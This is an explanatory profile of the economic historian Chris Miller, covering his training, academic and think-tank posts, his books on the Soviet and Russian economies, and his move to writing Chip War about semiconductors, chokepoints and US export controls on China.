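# Chris Miller: from Russian economic history to the analysis of semiconductors

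## Who is Chris Miller, and how was he trained?

Chris Miller is an American economic historian and a professor at the Fletcher School, the graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University. He wrote three books on Russia, two about the Soviet and Russian economies and one about Russian policy in East Asia. He then looked into why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing, which led him to write *Chip War* (2022), a prize-winning history of the computer chip. AI runs on advanced chips that only a few companies can make, so people who follow the rivalry between the United States and China over AI now consult him.

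Some of those people are legislators. Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, addressed a subcommittee of the US Senate on computing power, brain power and electrical power. (He is neither the Christopher Miller who reports for the Financial Times nor the Christopher C. Miller who briefly ran the Pentagon in 2020–21.)

### Harvard and the Bank of England

Miller grew up in the suburbs of Chicago, and nothing in his early schooling suggested he would study Russia. He read widely outside class and had no obvious interest in history when he reached Harvard. The fullest account of how that changed is a 2017 interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation, *Soviet Socialism with Chinese Characteristics?* In it, he recalled being drawn in by a year-long seminar with the historians Charles Maier and Niall Ferguson on the global history of international institutions and on international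 political economy. He remembered the class as incredibly ambitious, and it introduced him to the debates of economic history.

Some economic historians assemble statistics and use them to test hypotheses, much as economists do. Others write narrative history from archives. Miller mainly takes the second approach, and all three of his degrees are in history. On *Tech Unheard Episode 3*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm recorded in January 2025, he told Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, that he had studied some economics and other social science and found it interesting, but thought the best way to make sense of the world was to understand how it came to be.

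Miller took his BA in 2009 with a senior thesis called "The Bank of England's Response to Panic in the Nineteenth Century". Maier and Kathryn Boodry nominated it for the Hoopes Prize, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Hoopes winners recognized for outstanding scholarship* (2009). Srivatsa counted 83 undergraduate winners that year in the Harvard Crimson's *Recipients of Hoopes Prizes Announced*, so the honour was not a rare one. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *2008–2009 Student Prize Recipients* records that the thesis won Miller $4,000 for the Hoopes Prize and another $500 for the Colton Award.

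The thesis dealt with the English state, the money market, and how Britain acquired a lender of last resort. A lender of last resort, normally a central bank, lends to sound banks in a panic when nobody else will, so that fear alone does not bring them down. The subject is far from the Soviet economy, but it has something in common with Miller's later work, in which he repeatedly examines what a state can make an economy do and who is in a position to resist.

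### Yale, Russian and Chinese

Miller chose Yale for his doctorate because he wanted to work with Paul Kennedy and John Lewis Gaddis. Kennedy wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, on the link between economic strength and military power, and Gaddis is a leading historian of the Cold War. Neither specializes in how the Soviet economy worked. Miller told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that historians had debated the political economy of socialist countries such as the Soviet Union and China less extensively than that of Britain and Germany.

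Political economy is the study of how political power and interests shape economic policy, and how the economy shapes politics in turn. Miller's favourite illustration from those years compares the American and Soviet rust belts, regions of ageing heavy industry. It was politically possible for the United States to let its rust belt decline because a welfare state supported some of the people left behind. The Soviet Communist Party could not do the same, because Soviet factories supplied apartments, healthcare and schools. In Miller's phrase, they "were the welfare state". Closing one meant losing the housing and services it provided, a consequence an economist might miss by looking only at the factory's losses.

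The comparison also shows why interest groups matter so much in Miller's work. An interest group here is an organised sector, such as Soviet agriculture or the arms industry, that can block policies that would leave it with less money or power.

Miller began learning Russian to join the long-running arguments about Russia's economic history. He took up Chinese later, after deciding to compare Soviet reforms with Chinese ones, and then went to Moscow to find out which archives he could use. He was born in 1987 and was four when the Soviet Union dissolved, so he had no memories of it to draw on. He told Haas that the Soviet Union had struck him as an "extraordinary alternative universe", a system that made no sense yet lasted 70 years.

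Miller received an MA from Yale in 2011 and a PhD in 2015. Gaddis advised his dissertation, *Collapse: The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2015). The University of North Carolina Press published Miller's first book, under nearly the same title, in December 2016.

### The posts

Miller often held two or three positions at once, many of them short. Most of the dates before 2017 in this table come from an older CV on his website.

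| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–15 | Brookings Institution, Washington | Research consultant |
| 2013–14 | New Economic School, Moscow | Lecturer |
| 2013–14 (or 2012–14) | Carnegie Moscow Center | Visiting researcher |
| 2014–15 | Hoover Institution, Stanford | Research associate |
| 2015–16 | German Marshall Fund's Transatlantic Academy | Fellow |
| 2015–17 | Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy, Yale | Associate director |
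| 2017 to at least 2022 | Foreign Policy Research Institute | Head of Eurasia research |
| 2017–22 | Fletcher School | Assistant professor |
| 2022 to about 2024 | Fletcher School | Associate professor |
| About 2024 to now | Fletcher School | Professor |
| By 2022 to about 2024 | American Enterprise Institute | Jeane Kirkpatrick Visiting Fellow |
| About 2024 to now | American Enterprise Institute | Nonresident senior fellow |

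Miller's start date at Carnegie is uncertain. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank in Philadelphia, dated it to 2012 when it announced his appointment as research director of its Eurasia programme (FPRI, 2017), a year earlier than the CV does. Either date could be right. Miller told Haas that he had lived in Russia for "a number of years", which fits the earlier date slightly better, but he also held an Alfa Fellowship, a scheme that placed young Western professionals in Russia, and that may account for some of the time. FPRI is the more reliable source for his post there, which it announced in March 2017, although the CV has him starting in 2018.

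The Mid-Coast Forum's *Chris Miller* describes some of what he did in these jobs. At the German Marshall Fund he studied how Russia uses economic tools in foreign policy. At Yale he helped to teach the course in grand strategy, which covers how states match their means to their long-term ends, and ran his own seminars on Russian economic history and the history of financial crises. His interest in financial crises dates back to his Bank of England thesis. By then he was also writing about China, including its debts and its Belt and Road programme of investment abroad. He was therefore interested in China, and in economic pressure between states, well before *Chip War*.

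In a later project, "The Moscow Consensus", Miller studied the Soviet Union's advice to poorer countries on how to modernise, according to the Wilson Center's *Chris Miller*. He compared the Soviet ideas with Western ones.

The Fletcher School hired Miller in 2017 largely as a Russia specialist. Introducing himself to the school's readers that year in *Faculty Spotlight*, he explained why understanding international politics requires understanding Russia. His first courses were on US foreign policy since 1898, current US–Russian relations, and Russian foreign policy from Peter the Great to Putin. He continued to teach about Russia after the success of *Chip War*. *Master of Microchips*, a Fletcher profile from the months after the book came out, lists his planned courses for autumn 2023 as Russia's foreign relations over 300 years and US–Russian relations.

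### Which titles are current

Miller has been an assistant, associate and full professor at Fletcher. Coursalytics' *Christopher Miller*, a course directory's copy of an old Fletcher profile, lists him as assistant professor from 1 July 2017 to 31 May 2022 and associate professor from 1 June 2022. *Chip War*, the book that made him widely known, came out that autumn, so his promotion to associate professor must have rested mostly on his three books on Russia. Only his promotion to full professor can owe much to *Chip War*.

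That second promotion is harder to date. The speakers' bureau WWSG (2023) listed him as an associate professor and AEI visiting fellow after *Chip War* won an award from the Council on Foreign Relations in 2023. The biography Arm published with the January 2025 podcast lists him as a full professor and nonresident senior fellow, so both changes probably happened in or around 2024. Arm may have revised its page since, but the Senate statement, which has a fixed date of December 2025, gives the same titles.

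Both titles are still correct. The Fletcher School's current faculty profile, *Christopher Miller*, lists him as Professor of International History and now puts technology and semiconductors ahead of Russia among his research interests. Both titles also appear in *Chris Miller, The Fletcher School at Tufts University* (2026), an April witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and in the newer biography on his website, which adds that he advises companies and investors.

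His old titles still appear online. A Tufts University business site lists him as an assistant professor. The older CV on his website lists him as an associate professor in one paragraph and an assistant professor, "2017–present", further down.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a think tank in Washington on the free-market right. It describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no institutional positions, so the views Miller publishes there are his own. He arrived before June 2022, since Persuasion's *Chris Miller* lists the visiting fellowship alongside his first rank at Fletcher. The fellowship is named after Jeane Kirkpatrick, Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations. AEI's notice for it, preserved on a job board as Hirebase's *Jeane Kirkpatrick Fellowship Program*, offers doctoral students, recent PhDs and junior faculty two years of research on foreign and defence policy.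 Miller no longer fits that description as a full professor, which may be the only reason his title changed. A nonresident fellow has a main job elsewhere, in Miller's case at Fletcher.

The tie is active. The page for AEI's 3 December 2026 commentary *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* listed Miller's appearances from the previous month on CNBC, NPR and two podcasts. Most were about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and none was about Russia.

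### The words of the chip debate

A semiconductor is a material, such as silicon, whose conductivity engineers can control. In business and politics, the word usually means a chip, which is a piece of silicon carrying many tiny switches (transistors) that process or store data. Miller told Haas that when he began his research, he was surprised to learn that a typical car contains hundreds of chips.

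Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to process data. It depends on how many chips someone has and how good those chips are. Developers need a great deal of it to train and run AI models, so if a country cannot get advanced chips, good programmers can only partly make up for the lack.

Whether a country can get chips depends on how the industry divides the work. Miller learned from people who were there that in the 1950s and 1960s, a firm like Texas Instruments made its own wafers, chemicals and test equipment because there were no suppliers. As the technology grew more complex, no single company could be good at all of it. Lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, came to need the best optical experts in Germany and the best chemical experts in Japan. Miller thinks this division of labour was to some degree inevitable and in many ways good, since chips would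 have improved more slowly inside national borders. But it left some stages with very few suppliers.

A stage like that is called a chokepoint because so few firms or countries control it that they can cut others off. Miller told The Fletcher School that no other industry is as concentrated, and that controlling access to its products brings geopolitical power as well as economic influence. People also use the word more loosely. *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026), a write-up of a talk Miller gave at Carnegie Mellon University, applies it to weaknesses in global supply chains that hold back progress as AI use spreads.

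Governments use export controls to exert pressure through a chokepoint. These rules forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. They work best on products that have no substitute, because a ban does little harm to a buyer who has many other sellers. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed its most sweeping restrictions yet on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Miller, who was still running FPRI's Eurasia programme, argued in an article listed on The Wire China's *Chris Miller* page that the policy had been seven years in the making and went back to the last days of the Obama administration.

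## What did Miller's three books on Russia argue?

In *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016), which grew out of his dissertation, Miller asks why the Soviet economy fell apart in about six years after being wasteful but stable for half a century. The comparison with China makes this question hard. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet Union in 1985, tried to reform its economy, and the country broke apart. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, had also inherited a planned economy run by a single party, but his reforms began three decades of rapid growth.

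In *Mikhail Gorbachev's Agricultural Reforms and the Politics of Perestroika*, a short early account of his archival work, Miller argued that Gorbachev and Deng had similar economic ideas but very different amounts of power. He rejects two other explanations of why Gorbachev's reforms failed. The usual one is that Gorbachev did things in the wrong order, allowing open criticism and contested elections before the economy had improved, whereas Deng freed the economy and kept a tight hold on politics. The other, from the left, is that Gorbachev dropped central planning too fast.

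### What Gorbachev took from China

Miller first had to show that Soviet leaders knew what Deng was doing. He used the archive of the Academy of Sciences, whose institutes worked much like think tanks and wrote memos on China for the Communist Party. He then read the Gorbachev Foundation's published records of discussions in the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, from those years to find out whether top leaders paid attention. He also interviewed surviving advisers, including Gorbachev's foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev.

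These sources show that Soviet interest in Asia's economies was real. Fyodor Burlatsky, a reform-minded scholar who advised Gorbachev, toured the Chinese countryside in the early 1980s and saw factories whose productivity had nearly doubled in four years, largely because they could keep their profits. "Look at China" became a standard line in Politburo arguments, according to the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview. Batson's *The Soviet Union's pivot to Asia* cites a remark by another adviser, Stanislav Shatalin, who wanted the country to learn from Japan, South Korea and China. Eastern Europe had less to offer as a model. Hungary had tried market-like prices since 1968, but its economy was hardly growing by the 1980s.

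In *Gorbachev versus Deng*, a long review of the book for the Journal of Economic Literature, the economist Sergei Guriev (2019) explains the Chinese method, known as the dual track. A farm or factory still had to deliver its planned quota at the state's price, but it could sell anything above the quota for whatever buyers would pay. People who depended on the old system kept their supplies, and producers had a reason to make more.

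Gorbachev tried Chinese-style reforms in the same three areas where Deng had started. The model for state enterprises was Sichuan province, where firms could now keep a share of the profits they used to hand over entirely to the state. The Soviet Law on State Enterprises (1987) required firms to finance themselves and allowed them to go bankrupt. But it almost entirely exempted the industries that filled "state orders", and many enterprises still paid tax at 90%, which left their managers little reason to produce more. A separate law let citizens work for themselves but broadly banned them from hiring anyone outside the family.

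China had also opened special economic zones such as Shenzhen to foreign investors. The Soviet Union began experimenting with a zone in Vladivostok in December 1988. The Chinese authorities insisted that foreigners own at least 25% of a venture, so that they would bring in money, while Soviet opponents of the zones, who saw foreign capital as a threat, wanted foreign ownership capped at 49%. Moscow and local officials quarrelled over the rules, and by the time the zones were running, the Soviet economy was collapsing. Some zones later served mainly to launder money out of the country.

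Farming was the area Gorbachev knew best. He had been the Politburo's chief official for agriculture since 1978, and his family had lived through Stalin's collectivisation. He wanted households to lease land from the collective farms on long contracts and profit from what they grew. Andrei Gromyko, a Politburo veteran, told him that the October 1917 revolution had already settled the question of ownership. By Miller's account, the farm lobby held off structural reform for five years while demanding higher subsidies.

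### Subsidies, rubles and empty shops

Miller thinks most of the obstruction came from three blocs, which Soviet officials called the defence-industrial, agro-industrial and fuel-energy complexes. Each included producers, their suppliers and customers, and their patrons high in the Party. The defence complex accounted for about a fifth of industrial output and three-quarters of research and development, and employed some 15 million people. The boundaries between sectors were also odd. For example, the Ministry of Machine-Building ran farms that produced more milk than many countries did.

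These blocs had formed since Stalin's death. Stalin had managers and officials shot so often that few cliques lasted long enough to defend an industry. Leonid Brezhnev, who ran the country from 1964 to 1982, promised officials "stability of the cadres". This was far more humane, but it also let the blocs become entrenched.

Gorbachev could not defeat the blocs, so he gave them money. Alongside the reforms he ran a policy called "acceleration", which invested heavily in the big sectors but achieved very little. At the height of the campaign, investment in farms rose by 16% and farm output fell by 8%, in a country that already had perhaps four times as many tractors as the United States. He also kept consumer prices low to avoid unrest, so the state was subsidising both food producers and consumers.

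The Soviet budget deficit was about 2% of GDP in 1985, 10% in 1990 and over 30% in 1991. Miller takes these figures from a World Bank report and warns that other scholars contest them. Soviet budget data were secret even from most of the leadership. When Gorbachev, already a Politburo member, asked Yuri Andropov for them in 1982, Andropov replied, "The budget is off limits to you." The deficit certainly grew rapidly, but the 1991 figure is especially hard to interpret because the government tripled its regulated prices partway through that year.

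At first the government borrowed, and foreign debt rose from 30% of GDP in 1985 to 80% in 1991. As lenders grew wary, it printed money. In a market economy, extra money pushes prices up, but Soviet shops had to sell at fixed prices. People with more rubles bought up whatever there was, queues grew, and black-market prices rose instead of official ones. Enterprises then had less reason to sell for rubles at the official price, which made the shortages worse. By 1991 food supplies were dangerously low even in Moscow.

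A popular rival explanation is the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which some writers attribute to a deal between Washington and Saudi Arabia. Miller told the Toynbee Prize Foundation that oil accounts for at most a quarter of the fiscal decline. Figures from the book, repeated by Guriev, are consistent with this. State revenue from foreign trade fell by about 2% of GDP, while the deficit widened by about 8 percentage points between 1985 and 1990. Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign cost roughly another 1% in lost vodka taxes. Most of the rest came from military spending, public investment and lower taxes on enterprise profits, all of which suited the lobbies.

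### Why Deng could do it

Deng had no comparable opponents. The Chinese army's share of industrial investment fell from 10% in the late 1970s to under 6% by 1986, and the generals put up with it. In the years just before he became leader, Gorbachev was not even allowed to see the details of the defence budget.

China's poverty also helped. Its farmers were close to starvation when Deng took over, and they fought for control of their own land. Soviet farm workers had received subsidies for decades and could reasonably expect to lose from change. Soviet GDP per head was still about four times China's in 1989, by the estimates Guriev uses. Miller also suggests that Mao's Cultural Revolution left nobody strong enough to resist Deng by wrecking the Chinese party's apparatus in the late 1960s, though he says this claim needs more research.

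If this is right, the complaint about the order of the reforms fails. *Looking Back a Quarter Century after the USSR's Collapse* (Miller, 2016), an excerpt from the book, argues that Gorbachev could never have used the Party to carry out reform because the lobbies dominated it, and that elections and public criticism were his only means of weakening the lobbies.

Miller applies the same reasoning to two hypothetical cases. In the first, Andropov, a former KGB chief who led the country for fifteen months before dying in 1984, lives longer. Putin reportedly believes that Andropov would have modernised the economy while keeping political control. Miller doubts it, because Brezhnev had all the authority he needed among conservatives in 1965 and still decided that a similar enterprise reform was not worth the political trouble. The second case is a Soviet crackdown like the one at Tiananmen in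 1989, which China followed with three years of austerity. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 were very unlikely to do the same, because they included representatives of the collective farms and state enterprises, whose own budgets would have been cut.

### How well does the argument hold up?

Batson and Guriev both point out that Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo had made a similar argument about interest groups in 1994. Miller added archival evidence that Gorbachev's circle studied Deng's reforms closely and tried to copy them.

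Guriev finds the political argument compelling and thinks the 1991 coup supports it. Historians can rarely tell whether a ruler was right to fear a coup, since a ruler who is afraid enough avoids provoking one. Here the coup happened, and people from the sectors Miller names took part. But the coup is weaker evidence than it seems. The plotters struck two days before Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty handing power to the Soviet republics, so they were reacting to a threat to the union rather than to subsidy cuts. They also failed within days, which leaves it uncertain whether a coup in 1987 would have succeeded.

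Guriev questions the choice of lobbies. The book singles out defence, farming and energy on the basis of one reference to an essay by Yevgeny Yasin, a reform insider, who names the three without justifying the choice. Miller's list also changes. In his early research summary he lists heavy industry instead of energy, and in the book's conclusion he refers to a coalition of the military, industry and agriculture.

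Two other groups may have mattered as much. The central Party apparatus and the KGB wanted to preserve the system itself, and probably no subsidy could have bought them off. The leaders of the fifteen republics saw that Moscow could no longer pay or coerce them, and concluded they would do better on their own.

Guriev also gives weight to incompetence. The speaker of the Russian parliament, a professor of economics, believed it was an "iron law" that more money produced more output, and George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, gave Gorbachev informal seminars in basic economics. This matters for Miller's verdict because a leadership that misunderstood money could have been replaced by a better one, whereas if the lobbies were unbeatable, it was too late to reform by 1985. Miller has not been quite consistent on this point. The book says there was "no way out" by the time Gorbachev took power,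 but the earlier summary suggests that Gorbachev might have outmanoeuvred the lobbies had he democratised sooner.

If reform would have made the country richer, Gorbachev could in principle have promised the losers a share of the gains, but Guriev argues that nobody believed he could keep such a promise. The dual track has the same weakness. If a factory suspects that its suppliers will ignore their quotas and sell at market prices, it has to charge market prices too in order to pay for its materials, and soon nobody delivers at the planned price. Gorbachev's government, unlike China's, could not enforce the quotas.

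The review of *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* in *Reviews in History* is more critical. The reviewer accepts the evidence on China but denies that the lobbies stopped the reforms from having an effect. Gorbachev's main economic laws all came into force, and in the reviewer's account they did enormous damage. Enterprises used their new freedom to refuse government contracts and to make fewer goods at higher prices, while tax revenue fell. Miller's argument resembles Gorbachev's own defence of his record, and the reviewer suspects that Miller missed the reforms' effects because his sources come largely from Gorbachev's foundation and allies, with little from Gosplan, the state planning agency.

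Miller can answer part of this objection. The lobbies did not need to block a law if they could keep the freedom it gave managers and remove the discipline, and such a partial reform could easily do more harm than none. Guriev's point about enforcement leads to the same conclusion. The reviewer's other complaint, that nationalism and the republics outside Moscow hardly appear, is harder to answer. Miller explains very well why the Soviet state went bankrupt, but bankruptcy alone does not explain why it broke up into fifteen countries along the borders of its republics.

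Two decades earlier, the political scientist Jerry Hough (1997) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Democratization and Revolution in the USSR, 1985-91*. He argued that Gorbachev had the power he needed and misused it. Hough saw Premier Nikolai Ryzhkov and the "bureaucrats" in his government as the serious economic reformers, and wrote that Gorbachev opposed the key steps towards a market at every stage. In Hough's account, Gorbachev wanted democracy to produce near-universal agreement and would not use it to force through painful choices.

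The dispute is over whether Gorbachev fought for hard measures and lost, or avoided them. He clearly fought over farming but mostly avoided a fight over the budget, where the Politburo knowingly chose to print money rather than confront the lobbies. Guriev adds that Gorbachev never built a reform party and did not introduce direct presidential elections, which might have given him some independent authority. Miller attributes Gorbachev's caution to a realistic fear of being overthrown. The Politburo records can show that he was afraid, but not how far he could safely have gone.

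### *Putinomics* and the war economy

The lobbies lost their power only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, cut defence spending by roughly 75% between 1992 and 1999 and confronted the farms separately. The gas industry, now called Gazprom, survived almost unchanged. Miller's second book, *Putinomics: Power and Money in Resurgent Russia* (2018), is about what Putin did with the state he inherited.

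Miller argues that Putin and his officials ranked their aims. Budget stability came first, with low debt and inflation under control. Social peace came second, which meant preserving jobs and paying pensions on time, even if wages and growth suffered. Private firms could pursue efficiency where this did not interfere with the first two aims. The policy was mediocre for growth, but Miller thinks it was surprisingly successful at keeping Putin in power, despite the corruption. High oil prices helped in the 2000s, though Venezuela also had oil and ended up with hyperinflation. In 2018, soon after the book was published, the government raised the pension age despite protests, putting the budget ahead of popularity, consistent with this ranking.

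After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the war took priority over all three aims. The government's earlier caution helped at first, since its low debt let it absorb sanctions even after Western countries froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves. Military spending then rose to an estimated 7.1% of GDP in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and that October the central bank raised its interest rate to 21% to hold down inflation. Officials have not abandoned budget discipline. They raised value-added tax in January 2026 to help pay for the war, and their policy is still far from the money-printing of 1991. But the arms industry again has priority in the budget, and the government will find it hard to withdraw the money when the fighting stops. *Putinomics* is a better guide to the habits that let Russia afford the war than to the economy the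 war has produced.

### Why Russia keeps turning to Asia

Gorbachev's interest in China was part of a wider turn to the east. While preparing a speech for Vladivostok in 1986, he told his speechwriters that civilisation was moving towards the Pacific. Miller's third book, *We Shall Be Masters* (2021), traces similar enthusiasms back three centuries. Russians colonised Alaska and had outposts in California and Hawaii, then gave them all up. The tsars built a railway to the Pacific and lost a war to Japan soon afterwards. Stalin hoped for a sphere of influence in Asia, but within a decade of his death Moscow and Beijing were open rivals.

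Miller thinks Russia keeps turning to Asia because it always seems to offer land, markets or glory, and keeps losing interest because most Russians live thousands of miles away in Europe. Holding a position on the Pacific is expensive, and few people in the capital have wanted to keep paying for it once the early promises fell through. The present turn has a different cause, the sanctions that have closed much of Europe to Russian trade since 2022. They make it harder for Russia to lose interest in China and return to its European customers. Even so, when Gazprom signed a memorandum in September 2025 for a second large gas pipeline to China, the two sides had yet to agree on a price.

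## How did a historian of Russia come to write about computer chips?

Miller originally planned to write a book on missiles and the Cold War arms race. He was puzzled that the Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons in huge numbers and put the first satellite and the first person into space, but never mastered small, cheap, reliable computers, even though its leaders knew how much these would matter to the military. He gave his fullest account of what happened next in a late 2022 podcast interview, Analyse Asia's *The Rise of Asia from the Semiconductors' POV with Chris Miller*.

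Miller moved from missiles to chips after learning that a missile's engines are fairly simple and that "the complicated part," as he told the investment firm Baillie Gifford, "is the guidance computer." Early computers often filled a room, but the Pentagon needed one that would fit in a nose cone, and chips made this possible. In a book talk at UCLA, Miller said that the first two major orders for chips were for the guidance computers of the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman nuclear missile. Explaining why Soviet missiles were less accurate than American ones therefore requires looking at Soviet chips.

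Miller presented this part of the research at a Hoover Institution (2021) seminar, more than a year before the book came out. In the 1970s President Carter authorised several highly accurate weapons that used Silicon Valley's best chips, and when the United States began to deploy them in the 1980s, Moscow had no response. Soviet defence officials feared that a precise enough strike, even a non-nuclear one, might disable their nuclear forces. By Miller's account, the Soviet leaders Ronald Reagan faced were already convinced they had lost the arms race.

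### From missiles to trade

Two discoveries led Miller to broaden what had begun as a military history. The first came from news coverage in 2017 and 2018, when the United States was starting to restrict the supply of chip technology to ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Miller learned from the coverage that even China's largest technology companies relied on American chips. He said in The British Army Review's *When the Chips Are Down* that he had never seen a semiconductor at that point.

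The second was in the trade statistics, which showed that China spent more on importing chips than oil. Miller told Baillie Gifford that he downloaded the data four times because the result "seemed so absurd". Chips also made up over 40% of Taiwan's exports and over 15% of South Korea's. He was used to thinking of oil as a strategic commodity and decided that he had misunderstood globalisation. He also told The British Army Review that he probably wouldn't have written the book if 90% of the most advanced processors came from Switzerland instead of Taiwan.

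Miller has given different dates for the start of the work. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World* (2023), he put it at around 2015 or 2016. His remarks to Baillie Gifford and The British Army Review both point to about 2017. The earlier date may refer to the missile project and the later one to the chip book it turned into. Either way, he did the research while working on his second and third books on Russia. He began writing in 2020 and finished in early 2022, near the peak of a worldwide chip shortage.

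Miller had no technical training, so he interviewed people in the industry. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, recalled on the company's podcast that he got an unexpected email from Miller and wondered why a history professor would want to talk to him. Miller also interviewed veterans of early chipmakers such as Texas Instruments, which he called one of the most fun parts of the research.

Miller told the Carnegie Council (2023) that he had expected to write mostly about inventors. Through his interviews and reading, he came to think that the people who made the inventions cheap enough to mass-produce deserved just as much attention. His main example is Morris Chang, who spent almost three decades at Texas Instruments and in 1987 founded the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

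Miller still checked sources like a historian. Michael Boskin, an economic adviser to the first President Bush, supposedly said that it makes no difference whether a country produces potato chips or computer chips. Miller wanted to use the line in his book but could not find its source, so he emailed Boskin, who denied having said it.

### Why the Soviet chip industry fell behind

The Soviet Union had the money and talent to make chips. In his Wall Street Journal essay *Why Russia Lacks 'Smart' Weapons*, Miller describes how Nikita Khrushchev's government built a city outside Moscow, Zelenograd, to design chips for the military. Soviet engineers made their first chip only four years after the Americans did.

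The Soviets had help from abroad. Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, two American engineers who defected after the FBI broke up the Rosenberg spy ring, worked on Soviet computers. Miller thinks the knowledge Soviet scientists gained legally was more important. One exchange student, Anatoly Trutko, studied semiconductor engineering at Stanford in 1959 and went home to run a major Soviet chip facility. Another, Boris Malin, came back from a year in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments chip in his luggage. The official in charge of Soviet microelectronics told him to "copy it one-for-one, without any deviations."

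Copying became the general policy. Although the Soviet Union used the metric system, its factories had chipmaking tools that measured in inches, because this made American designs easier to reproduce. Copying had worked well enough for the atomic bomb, but chips went out of date much faster. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the 1960s, a trend called Moore's Law after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. At that rate, a perfect copy that takes four years to get into production has a quarter as many transistors as the chips then on sale. According to Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, the CIA also made sure that many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty.

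Miller also blames the small size of the Soviet market. Robert Noyce, who ran the early Californian chipmaker Fairchild, sold his first chips to the military at high prices, but he saw that it would never buy millions of them. He used the military money to reach civilian customers, who paid less per chip but bought far more. Soviet factories supplied the Soviet armed forces and a few allied ones in Eastern Europe. Their production runs were too short to spread costs over as many chips, and they had no foreign customers to force them to improve.

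Their labour costs were also higher. In the early years workers had to attach wires to chips by hand, and an American company opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in 1963, only five years after the invention of the chip. Japanese and European firms also moved this work to cheaper parts of Asia, but the Soviet Union never did.

Soviet generals understood what their military lacked. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, predicted long-range guided weapons and unmanned aircraft, and Miller says that Pentagon officials came to understand this change partly by reading Soviet analysis. The 1991 Gulf War went much as Soviet theorists had expected, but with American weapons. Russia has not fully closed this gap. Miller cites estimates that at least 80% of the munitions its air force used in Syria were unguided.

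### What carried over from the Russia books

Miller came to chips with the same kind of question he had asked in the Gorbachev book, which was why China could reform a planned economy when the Soviet Union could not. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, he said he became interested in chips because he wanted to understand why some countries can produce certain advanced technologies and others can't. The two Soviet cases are also similar, since Gorbachev borrowed Chinese reforms without the political strength that made them work in China, and the chip ministry borrowed American designs without the customers that made them profitable.

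Miller explains the Soviet failure in chips quite differently, though. Interest groups are central to the Gorbachev book, where the arms industry takes far too much of the country's money and talent. In the chip story, that same privileged industry gets what it wants but still fails, because its market was too small and it was isolated from foreign suppliers. Lobbies may have contributed, since ministries that served the military had little to gain from building a consumer market, but Miller does not emphasize this when he explains the failure in interviews.

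*Chip War* also gives engineers and executives much of the space that party officials had in Miller's earlier books. Two university presses published those books, while Simon & Schuster published *Chip War*, which has short chapters written for a general audience.

### The book and the October 2022 controls

*Chip War* argues that nobody can understand modern military power, the world economy or the technology industry without understanding chips. Moore's Law made computing power cheap enough to put in almost everything. Governments were involved from the start because they wanted chips for weapons. As chips became harder to make, only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, remained at each stage of production. One of them, TSMC, came to make about 90% of the most advanced processors, and it makes them in Taiwan, which China claims. These chokepoints have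 made competition over chips part of the contest for power between the United States and China.

The book appeared at the beginning of October 2022. On 7 October, the Biden administration issued its new export controls (Good Authority, 2022). They banned the sale to China of AI chips above a certain level of performance, including Nvidia's best, and restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines so that China could not easily make substitutes.

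The rules could affect companies outside the United States because American technology is widespread in the industry. Miller had said in EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022), published five days earlier, that most of the chips China imports are subject to American export restrictions because their makers use American design software or American machines.

Miller was less surprised by the controls than many people. In *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, he said that Washington was worried about Chinese intentions towards Taiwan and had few other ways to influence Chinese military capabilities over the next five to ten years. He added that some Chinese firms were catching up with the help of imported tools. Smith had expected the United States to hold the controls back as a threat. Miller thought the case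 for waiting was weak, since the threat of sanctions had just failed to stop Russia from attacking Ukraine. He told Ezra Klein that AI was the other main reason for the controls, because officials expected it to have major military and intelligence uses and knew that developers would train it on American chips.

The timing helped the book a great deal. When Miller received the gold medal at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Arthur Ross Book Award* ceremony, the presider joked that the administration had read *Chip War* and then acted on it. Miller replied that correlation and causation were open to debate, and later thanked the administration for the publicity. The book had been on sale for only a few days when the rules came out, so it can hardly have shaped them. Miller also called the book "a work of history, not a work of recommendations per se".

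*Chip War* won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award for 2022, the Council's prize for 2023, and a history prize from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2024. In November 2026 the film-maker Darren Aronofsky signed on to produce a documentary based on the book.

### An economist's objections

Economic historians had more reservations. In the Journal of Economic History, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) calls *Chip War* engaging and the first book-length history of the industry to focus on the national security case for supporting it. He also credits Miller with being the first to describe in detail how Soviet and Chinese policy responded to the American lead, but he finds the book less successful as economic history.

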